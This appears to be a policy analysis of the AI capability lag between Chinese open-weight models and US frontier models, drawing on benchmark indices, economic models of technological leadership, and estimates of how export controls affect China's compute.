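|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
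| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

The new version of the index accounts for all of the gap's growth from three points on 23 October to 12. The gap grew by about seven more points when a new American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. It scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which puts K3.1 Pro about 19 points behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave the gap as 11 to 12 points on 4 December, which matches the scores of October's leading models.

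K3.1 Pro's lag in months is measured from when a US model first reached its level, so the release of Fable 5.2 did not change it. Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and K3.1 Pro scored 337, but Raschka's 93 days still run from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which was the first to reach K3.1 Pro's level.

Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis changed the index to hurt Moonshot, and it had been planning version 5 for months. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions "to prevent gaming" and said it had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. American scores have fallen too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported a score of 66 for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by 23 October it had fallen to 53.

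Comparing index points from different months can mislead when the index's tests have changed. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5. The gap was three points after K3's launch in July and three again when K3.1 Pro appeared. It then rose to 12 because of the new tests.

Testers have good reason to keep changing the tests, because followers tend to catch up on old ones. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on the benchmarks of each period, setting the best result on each benchmark to 100. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. But OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model three months earlier, and competition had moved to harder problems.

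K3.1 Pro's results in version 5 are very uneven. It had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other work at a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, slightly above the 65.7% Moonshot had reported. But K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, against 68% for Opus 5.5. No open-weight model scored above 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's work, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

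### Public and private tests

FrontierCode's tasks are secret, so developers can't tune their models to them as they can to public ones. That may help explain the difference between the two coding results.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 found that open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on nine public tests, and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The researchers measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same threshold, with thresholds usually set at every five percentage points. The results draw on about 110 of these gaps. For the period after July 2024, counting only Chinese open-weight models hardly changed the results.

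By this method, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. DeepSeek-R1 passed several thresholds that month, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Raschka's series gives the same lag for R1, 130 days, but shows the lag shrinking after that. The two series diverge partly because the 17-benchmark comparison came before K3 and K3.1 Pro, which account for the low figures in Raschka's series.

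GLM-5.2 shows the same split between public and private tests as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Z.ai said its model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would have put it no more than two months behind. But in CAISI's results, it scored about four points below the older Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and about 18 points below it on the private PortBench.

The eight-to-ten-month figure could also be too high. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies occasionally set the models up badly. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

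The secrecy of test questions can't be the whole explanation either. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects, has a private test set, yet in July Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 came second only to Fable 5, though it took about two and a half times as long per task. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro lagged furthest on HLE-Diamond and the scientific research tasks, and Artificial Analysis describes neither as private.

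The measured gap also depends on the type of task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, which requires a model to plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

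Chinese models are most likely two to five months behind on familiar work, such as standard coding problems, and further behind on new, long or specialised work. A single figure for the lead averages over both, so it depends heavily on the mix of tasks measured.

### Who cites which figure

Companies tend to cite results that favour their own products or causes. Moonshot's own benchmarks showed K3.1 Pro roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, Willison reported. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, announced in September that open models had "caught up" on capability and price. It cited a three-point gap on the Intelligence Index, eight weeks before the index's new version widened the gap to 12. However, Mozilla also gave Epoch's average lag of four months.

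Government figures are less closely aligned with the policies of the agencies that publish them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had declared that American AI dominates, so finding a long US lead would have suited it. Yet CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and only four months behind the US in hacking.

AISI measures the lag in months because it regards the lag as time to prepare. Companies and public bodies can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get the same abilities in a model without safeguards. A government could cite AISI's figures to support restricting open-weight models, but AISI also describes their benefits, including privacy and independence from suppliers. It advises organisations to strengthen their defences.

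People can use the same figure to argue for opposite policies. A supporter of export controls may think a four-month lead is too short to risk, while an opponent may see it as proof that four years of controls have failed. They would need to agree on what is keeping the lead at four months before they could settle the argument.

### Price, adoption and the value of a few months

Some analysts doubt that months of lead are the right measure. Most customers don't need the best model. When several models can do a job reliably, a company may choose the cheapest, and the economic benefits go to whoever uses AI widely. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest is more about economics than ability, and predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive work. If so, a country could keep its lead in months and still lose most of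 the world's customers.

Prices partly support this argument. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running the Chinese models may differ.

Extra ability is expensive at the top of the range. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, about 2.6 times the $10.04 for Opus 5.5 in October, and scores seven points higher. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

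But China's price advantage has shrunk as its models have improved. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's cost per task at 94 cents, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. Moonshot later priced K3.1 Pro at $10 per million tokens, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

American companies also compete on price. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI had matched or undercut GLM-5.2's 32 cents per task within about a week. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of them, cost 21 cents. A Chinese company that catches up in ability can't count on winning customers with lower prices.

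Greater ability also does not guarantee adoption. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Yet K2 Thinking solved 56% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, while gpt-oss solved 43%. Size may be one reason for the gap in downloads, since K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion and needs much less hardware. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one copy can serve millions of people and many customers use these models over a network without downloading them.

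Defenders of the focus on capability reply that capability drives adoption in the uses that matter most. Kan and colleagues expect AI's economic impact to become even more concentrated in particular fields. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity, where a slightly better answer can be worth far more than it costs. Interconnects suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback, and argues that investment depends on revenue. The company with the best model could then attract customers whose revenue funds the next one, so even a short lead would help it stay ahead.

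A model's capability and price also depend on how much compute it uses on each answer. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. At its lowest setting, it costs about a tenth as much but scores 35, well below K3.1 Pro's 46. Part of the American advantage at the top of the index therefore comes from using more compute on each answer, which a developer short of chips can't easily do for millions of customers.

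The value of a lead of a few months depends on the use. An office that wants to sort its invoices loses little by waiting five months for a cheaper model. Widespread adoption hardly matters for hacking, because an attacker needs only one copy of a good enough model.

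## What does economic theory say about the price of staying ahead?

Economic models of technological leadership mostly deal with what a leader pays to keep inventing and what a follower pays to copy. Most of these models predate modern AI and concern ordinary products, but they still help explain why a shrinking lead can make leadership more expensive in one case and cheaper in another.

### Inventing and copying

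Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, divided the world into a North that invents products and a South that later learns to make them. Both processes run at fixed rates. The share of all products that only the North can make settles at

innovation rate / (innovation rate + copying rate).

If the North adds 10% to the world's products each year and the South learns to make 10% of the North's exclusive ones, the North keeps half of all products to itself. If copying doubles to 20%, the North's share falls to a third, and it has to invent twice as fast to get back to half. Northern workers earn more than Southern workers because only the North can make these products, so the North has to keep inventing to hold its income.

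Inventing faster does not keep each product exclusive for longer, though. At a copying rate of 10% a year, a product stays exclusive for ten years on average, and at 20%, for five. Doubling its rate of invention gives the North more exclusive products, but at the 20% rate the South still copies each one after about five years. A country could therefore recover its income without changing its lead measured in time.

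Krugman's model assumes fixed rates of invention and copying. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, let companies choose how much to invent or copy by comparing costs with expected profits. The risk of copying works like a higher interest rate, because a Northern company discounts its future profits by the interest rate plus the yearly rate of copying. With interest at 5%, a product that earns $1 billion a year until a rival copies it, and nothing afterwards, is worth about $570 million at launch if copying takes seven months on average. If copying takes three and a half months, the product is worth about $290 million. This example exaggerates the loss for AI companies, which keep many of their customers when a rival catches up, but a shorter lead still reduces what a private company can expect to earn from being first.

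Krugman found that a larger Northern workforce would lower Northern wages relative to Southern ones. Grossman and Helpman found that it would raise them if companies choose how much to invent and copy, because a larger workforce then changes the rates of both.

Economic models differ on whether copying gets more expensive or cheaper as the follower catches up. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) models copying as cheaper than inventing while there is plenty to copy, but more expensive as less is left, so the follower slows down. Grossman and Helpman assumed instead that copying gets cheaper with practice, because a company in the follower country learns something from each product it copies that helps it copy the next.

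AI has looked more like the first case. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months in February 2026. He thought the lag would most likely be six to nine months in the future, with the best closed models continually opening up new tasks that the others then try to match. This is weak evidence of rising copying costs, because the lag would also hold steady if both sides' resources grew at the same rate.

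### What a month of lead costs

A very simple model can put a price on the lead in months. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, both grow at the same rate g, and equal effective compute produces equally capable models. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after a time of

lead = ln(R) / g.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is ln(10), or about 2.3, and a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute is 12 months ahead. If growth rises to thirtyfold a year in both countries, g is about 3.4 and the lead falls to about eight months, even though the leader still has ten times as much compute. To get back to a 12-month lead, the leader would need 30 times the follower's effective compute.

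Suppose the follower spends $10 billion a year and both countries pay the same price for effective compute. The leader's costs are then as follows.

| Lead | Leader's bill, tenfold growth | Cost of the last month | Leader's bill, thirtyfold growth | Cost of the last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $18 billion | $3 billion | $23 billion | $6 billion |
| 6 months | $32 billion | $6 billion | $55 billion | $14 billion |
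| 12 months | $100 billion | $17 billion | $300 billion | $74 billion |

This fits poorly with the idea that short leads are expensive. With tenfold annual growth, the twelfth month of lead costs more than five times as much as the third, because each extra month multiplies the total cost by 1.21. If a leader spends less and lets its lead shrink, the next month of lead costs less to add. If prices also rise with demand, as when companies bid for scarce chips, long leads cost even more than the table shows.

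So if an extra month of lead costs more when the lead is short, something besides the lead must have changed. The next table starts with a leader spending $100 billion, a follower spending $10 billion and tenfold growth, then changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Lead | Cost of one more month | Bill for a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | $21 billion | $100 billion |
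| Growth rises to thirtyfold in both countries | 8.1 months | $33 billion | $300 billion |
| The follower doubles its spending to $20 billion | 8.4 months | $21 billion | $200 billion |
| The follower gets a tenth of the leader's effective compute free | 8.4 months | $54 billion | No amount is enough |

The lead falls to about eight months in each case, but the price of one more month of lead ranges from $21 billion to $54 billion. Faster progress raises that price because each month of lead represents more progress.

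Extending the lead by another month costs the leader 21% of its own spending, however much the follower spends. But holding a given lead costs more as the follower spends more. For every $1 billion the follower adds, the leader has to add $10 billion to stay 12 months ahead, but only $1.8 billion to stay three months ahead.

Leakage is the most expensive case because the follower gets a tenth of the leader's compute free, representing theft or imitation, and that amount grows as the leader spends more. The leader can never have ten times the follower's effective compute, however much it spends, so it can never get back to a 12-month lead. Halving the leak would lengthen the lead from 8.4 to 9.9 months. The leader would have to double its spending to $200 billion to get the same result.

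These figures make the actual lead look small for the money behind it. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, which implies that American developers have about 3.8 times the effective compute of Chinese ones if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 7.3 times if it grows thirtyfold. Lambert wrote that the top three American companies had "vastly more resources" than the developers of open models and that many people would have expected their margin to grow. He suggested that the logarithm might explain why it hadn't. At tenfold annual growth, doubling the American compute advantage adds only 3.6 months to the lead.

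The logarithm can explain why a lead is short, but not why it doesn't grow when the leader's resource advantage grows. In mid-2026 Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, still called it surprising that American companies' extra compute had not widened the margin. In the model's terms, progress may have sped up, so that a larger R did not lengthen the lead. Chinese methods may have improved faster than American ones, American methods may have leaked, or American companies may have used the extra compute to serve customers or for other purposes besides improving their models.

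The formula also assumes that the follower would keep up its pace if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of AI development where the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion from the leader. It separates the calendar lag, the usual look-back figure, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two can differ widely. In the simple model with tenfold growth, if the leader halted and the follower's growth dropped to threefold once it had nothing new to copy, a follower six months behind would need almost 13 months to catch up. The more the lag shrinks because of diffusion, the more it understates how far ahead the leader is.

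### The follower's discount

A follower does not pay what the leader paid. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs a sixth of the compute to reach the same ability a year later. If the better methods reach both countries at once, a follower that matches a model T months later needs

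6^(−T/12)

of the original compute. After 14 months, the longest lag Epoch has measured, that is 12% of the leader's bill. After seven months it is 35%, and after three months it is 64%.

A Chinese developer that wants to be three months behind instead of seven therefore needs about 80% more compute for each model it matches. Each month it gains raises the requirement by 16%. This produces Barro and Sala-i-Martin's rising cost of copying without assuming that copying gets harder, because a shorter lag gives the follower less time to benefit from better methods.

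The discount is sensitive to both assumptions. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, matching a model after seven months would take 53% of the original compute rather than 35%. If efficiency improved at the rate first assumed but American companies kept their methods secret for three months, the follower would have only four months of improvement to use and would need 55%. The calculation also leaves out the follower's other savings, because a company that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for.

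Rising costs limit how closely a follower can afford to trail the leader. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly by late 2026, with the effects showing in their models three to nine months later. If that happens, the American lead could grow without any new spending in the United States.

### Do close rivals spend more?

Economists have used models of patent races, in which companies compete to finish an invention first, to study how much rivals choose to spend. In early results, the follower had little influence. In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If competition affects the winner at all, it does so only in the first stage.

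Two years later, the same economists added uncertainty about the technology and reached a different result. In the main model of Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their effort as the gap narrows. If AI works the same way, both countries will spend more as the US lead shrinks.

Patent races have a finishing line, but AI may not. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models a contest that never ends. Each industry has two companies, and one that falls behind must draw level before it can take the lead. A company's research effort depends on how much more it would earn by moving up a step. Level companies have the most to gain, because competition holds down their profits until one gets ahead, so they typically do more research than any leader. When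 they are level, both companies also push the frontier forward, rather than only the leader.

Copying has two opposite effects in this model. It makes innovation less rewarding, because a lead won't last, but it also brings rivals level more often, and companies try hardest when they are level. In the simplest version of the model, a lead can be only one step. The figures here also assume that the leader takes all the profit, and they ignore interest. Units are chosen so that each level company makes one advance a year when free copying is impossible, and the frontier then moves 0.34 steps a year. If laggards can catch up for free about once a year, each level company's rate drops to 0.41, but the frontier speeds up to 0.46 steps a year. If they can do so four times a year, each level company's rate drops to 0.12 and the frontier slows to 0.23.

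By this reasoning, some leakage to China could speed up American progress, and too much would slow it. But the model measures growth for the whole economy, regardless of who is ahead. A government that cares about its lead would count the same leakage as a loss, even if it made its own companies innovate faster.

Data from British industry give some support to the idea that close rivals innovate more. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted each company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and used profit margins to measure competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Industries whose companies were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition. To check that competition was the cause, they used reforms that had changed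 competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and found the same pattern.

The evidence is weaker for spending than for patents. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they found the same shape, but with a much smaller sample it was not statistically significant. Their theory also assumes that a leader does no research, because the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader moves ahead. American AI companies clearly don't fit that assumption.

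Laboratory experiments have only partly confirmed the race models. *Racing with uncertainty*, a working paper with the same main title as the 1987 article, had people play the patent race. Contrary to the theory, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not lead the race towards monopoly. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* and found that players made the most effort on average when tied. People seem to try hardest when level, but it's less certain that effort rises steadily as the gap narrows.

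If close rivals do spend more, part of the cost of a short lead is self-imposed. The extra spending also shortens the lead in months, because when both countries progress faster, the same advantage in effective compute represents less time. If the leader responds by spending even more, it could speed up the race again. Its models would improve sooner, but its lead would not necessarily grow.

### When slowing the rival pays

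A leader can also gain time by holding the follower back. In the simple model with tenfold growth, the leader can gain a month by raising its own effective compute by 21% or by cutting the follower's by 17%. If the leader spends $100 billion and the follower $10 billion, the leader would have to either spend $21 billion more or deny the follower $1.7 billion worth of compute. If the follower's spending grows to $20 billion, the leader has to deny it $3.5 billion worth. On these figures, slowing a small rival is much cheaper than outspending it, but the advantage shrinks as the rival grows. The figures leave out the costs of lost sales, enforcement and retaliation.

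Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, ask when a country can raise its income by curbing foreign innovation. In their model, countries trade and invest in research, and one government can use tariffs, export taxes and research subsidies. The government protects the prices of its country's exports by discouraging foreign research in the industries where the country exports most, and the country still benefits from foreign progress in the goods it imports.

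With only one industry, the motive to discourage foreign research fades. While the country's technology is below its long-run level, its government taxes exports more heavily than it otherwise would, to make foreign research less worthwhile. If the government cannot commit to future taxes, it also subsidises research at home. Both the extra tax and the subsidy disappear once the technology reaches that level.

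With several industries, the motive lasts, but it depends on the size of the rival. The best tariff on an industry rises with the country's net exports divided by the rival's production in that industry. Suppose net exports equal 40% of the rival's production in chips, and trade in textiles is balanced. With the main parameter set at 2, as in a numerical example by Bai and colleagues, the tariff on chips should be 20 percentage points higher than on textiles. If the rival doubles its chip production and net exports stay the same, the difference falls to 10 points.

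The ordinary export tax in the one-industry version also shrinks as the rival becomes more self-sufficient. With the same parameter, the best long-run tax falls from 100% when the rival makes half of what it buys to 62.5% when it makes 80%. Foreign availability weakens export controls in the same way.

These results have major limitations. In the basic model, the rival's government does not respond and technology does not spread between countries. When the rival can retaliate, both countries end up worse off. The model also covers taxes and tariffs, which raise revenue, while refusing an export licence raises none. The 25% fee on H200 sales fits the model more closely than a refused licence does. The model also counts only income, so a government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably accept a loss that would be a mistake on income grounds alone.

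*Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* uses another model of trade and research to examine how the United States responded to foreign competition from the 1980s. In its simulations, the research tax credit that Congress introduced in 1981 speeds up innovation at home and brings large gains in the long run. Tariffs help only in the very short run, and only if the other country does not retaliate. Later they cause large losses.

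### What American companies actually spend

The sums in these examples are small compared with what American companies invest. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

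The price of the lead over China is what American companies and the government would not have spent if China had no AI industry. Nobody can observe that amount directly, but most of this money isn't part of it. Much of the capital spending goes toward serving customers. Interconnects notes that training a strong model that is near the frontier, but not at it, costs little compared with running models on a large scale. Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

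American companies also compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another than most Chinese developers are to them, and in Aghion and colleagues' model, companies that are level with their rivals spend heavily to escape competition. Even without Chinese competition, a company that cut its research would lose customers to its American rivals.

Some of the spending only keeps progress going. If methods improve sixfold a year, developers need about 1.7 times as much computing power each year for effective compute to grow tenfold. Cheaper chips cover part of that increase, and higher spending has to cover the rest. If Chinese developers expand at the same rate, the lead doesn't change.

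Comparing the two countries' total spending would not answer the question either. Figures for private investment leave out money from Chinese state funds and local governments, and a dollar may buy less compute in a country that cannot freely import the best chips. Even an accurate spending ratio would differ from the ratio of effective compute, because it would include spending on serving customers as well as on training and would ignore differences in method.

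We can still roughly estimate the price of one more month of lead. Suppose the four companies put $74 billion, a tenth of their planned spending for 2026, into making better models. That share is invented. The simple model then puts the next month of lead at about $16 billion with tenfold growth and $24 billion with thirtyfold growth. Both figures assume that none of the improvement leaks to China, and the month costs more if some does.

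## Do export controls buy more or less time when the rival is close?

Blocking a Chinese company from buying a chip today has little effect on the model it releases this year. The delay builds up over several years as older chips go out of use, and its length depends on how many chips China can replace and how fast AI is improving. Whether controls delay a close rival more than a distant one therefore depends on how the rival got close. To stay only two or three months behind, China needs nearly as much compute as the United States, which makes chip controls more effective. They have less effect if China caught up by making its own chips or by needing fewer of them.

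### From a blocked chip to a late model

AI developers use compute to train new models, run experiments that show which methods work, and answer users' requests. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company that loses chips can protect its next big training run by limiting customers' use or postponing experiments. If it postpones experiments, its next model may still arrive on time, with the harm appearing in the one after it, because the company has tested fewer new methods.

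Chips China already has delay the effect further. Recent generations have been used to train frontier models for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Suppose China's purchases of computing power double every year, each chip lasts four years, and the United States then blocks all new purchases. The table compares China's remaining compute with what it would have had without the block. It assumes that China still gets better methods, which improve sixfold a year according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

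| Time since the ban | Compute left if China replaces nothing | Delay | Compute left if it replaces a quarter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 3.7 months | 60% | 2.5 months |
| 2 years | 20% | 7.8 months | 40% | 4.4 months |
| 3 years | 7% | 13.1 months | 30% | 5.8 months |

After the first year, even a total ban delays China by less than four months. If China can replace a quarter of the blocked chips, the delay grows for four years and then levels off at just under seven months. Training and testing a model also take months, so users notice the delay even later.

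The real controls started more slowly. The October 2022 rule left Nvidia free to sell China the H800 for another year, and DeepSeek used that chip for V3 and R1 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). BIS had closed the H800 route only 15 months before R1's success in January 2025, which many people saw as proof that the controls had failed. An H800 bought in the summer of 2023 could remain useful for frontier training into 2027. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how Washington first applied the controls.

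Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also had a stockpile. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so the TSMC dies were enough for about 1.5 million chips. Analysts therefore can't tell from Huawei's sales how many chips China can make by itself.

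Controls on chipmaking equipment take longest to affect models, because a missing machine first reduces the supply of chips, then the number of experiments and only later the quality of models. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still relies on a process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Controls on components can work faster. The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of memory.

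### Is China short of chips?

The most widely quoted estimate, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The Council multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the chips' advertised processing speed. It assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, or 30% of Nvidia's 6.75 million. The average Nvidia chip would be about seven times as powerful. In 2027 Huawei would make four million chips, or 40% of Nvidia's number, but the average Nvidia chip would be about 20 times as powerful.

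The 4% and 2% figures come from the Council's optimistic case for Huawei, although other writers often repeat them as the forecast. In the middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips and its share falls to 1% in 2027. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips during the year. That is halfway between the 500,000 chips of that generation that the Council assumed in its middle case and the million in its optimistic one.

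Including Google and Cambricon would turn Huawei's 5% share for 2025 into a Chinese share of about 4%. Google designs its own AI chips, and the Council estimated that those made in 2025 had about a third of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, would have added only 12% to Huawei's total.

The compute each country can use differs from its chip output, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies obtain American chips. Other estimates try to measure usable compute. The Institute for Progress counted only chips made in 2026 and assumed no exports to China and no smuggling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, cites a study of how much compute each country would have if the US tightened export controls.

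| What is compared | Source | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, optimistic case for Huawei | Council on Foreign Relations | about 25 to 1 |
| The same in 2027 | Council on Foreign Relations | about 50 to 1 |
| Each country's share of compute made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | Institute for Progress | 21 to 1, up to 49 to 1 |
| The same with unlimited H200 exports | Institute for Progress | 1.2 to 1, up to 6.7 to 1 |
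| Compute available after tighter controls | Study cited by Anthropic | about 11 to 1 |
| Cloud companies' investment in AI data centres, 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | 7 to 1 |

The Institute's ranges are wide partly because newer American chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and nobody knew how much developers would use this feature. The range with H200 exports also depends on how many chips China would buy. Both the Institute and the Council favour tight controls, but they make fairly generous assumptions about Chinese production.

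Export controls don't explain the whole gap. Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups lack money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Council thinks the controls cause the low Chinese spending, because companies can't fill data centres with chips they aren't allowed to buy. Nvidia used to earn 20–25% of its revenue in China, which suggests Chinese companies would spend much more on its chips if they could.

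Chinese executives mostly agree that they are short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for V3.2 in December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These companies have a reason to stress the shortage because they want more chips. But DeepSeek made its point in a paper for other researchers, and Chinese newspapers have reported the same problem. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a Securities Times report that heavy training work still favours Nvidia's H100 and H200.

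The most specific evidence came a week after the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres took effect, when The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on two Chinese developers. It cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. Better American defences against distillation had already delayed it, and one source said the new chip rule could push it into 2027.

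The effect of a doubled release interval on the lead would depend on how much each new model improved. If Moonshot's yearly models were as close to the frontier on release day as its half-yearly ones are now, its average lag would grow by only three months, because users would wait longer for each update. If each model brought the same improvement as before but took twice as long, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. The forecast covers only Moonshot and assumes a complete loss of access, and another Chinese developer could release a strong model between Moonshot's releases. Z.ai responded to its own delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a redesigned model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like one three or four times as large.

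### A wide compute gap and a short lag

If the United States makes 20 or more times as much AI compute as China, a lag of three to seven months looks shorter than expected. One reason is that the compute needed to match a known ability falls quickly, perhaps faster than the sixfold a year assumed so far. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year, using models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with less training compute than any before them.

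The table shows how long a follower would have to wait before it could match a model with less compute than the leader used.

| Leader's training compute compared with follower's | Requirement falls 6-fold a year | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 times | 10.8 months | 7.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 10.0 months | 6.7 months |
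| 20 times | 20.1 months | 13.0 months | 8.8 months |

At MIRI's fastest rate, a twentyfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of less than nine months. The fastest rates may partly reflect leakage, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less compute to match it. They also measure the compute needed to catch up, which can fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

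Even so, the recent lags of two to seven months are more consistent with a gap in training compute of perhaps two to ten times than with one of 20 times. American companies have more than 20 times as much new domestic hardware, but they spread it across more experiments, more customers and several competing developers. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on a single training run. Chinese developers also still train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, including older, smuggled and rented ones, according to the Institute for Progress.

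Export controls may have widened the gap in hardware without much widening the gap between the best models. They may also have left Chinese companies with less capacity to run experiments and serve customers.

### Why the next rule may buy less time

China's domestic chips reduce what each export control withholds. In the simple model from the previous section, if China has D units of compute and a control denies it another X, the delay is

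ln((D + X) / D) / g,

where g is the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose the control denies China three million H200s, the number in the Council on Foreign Relations' example. Its optimistic case for Huawei in 2026 comes to roughly one million H200s' worth of compute.

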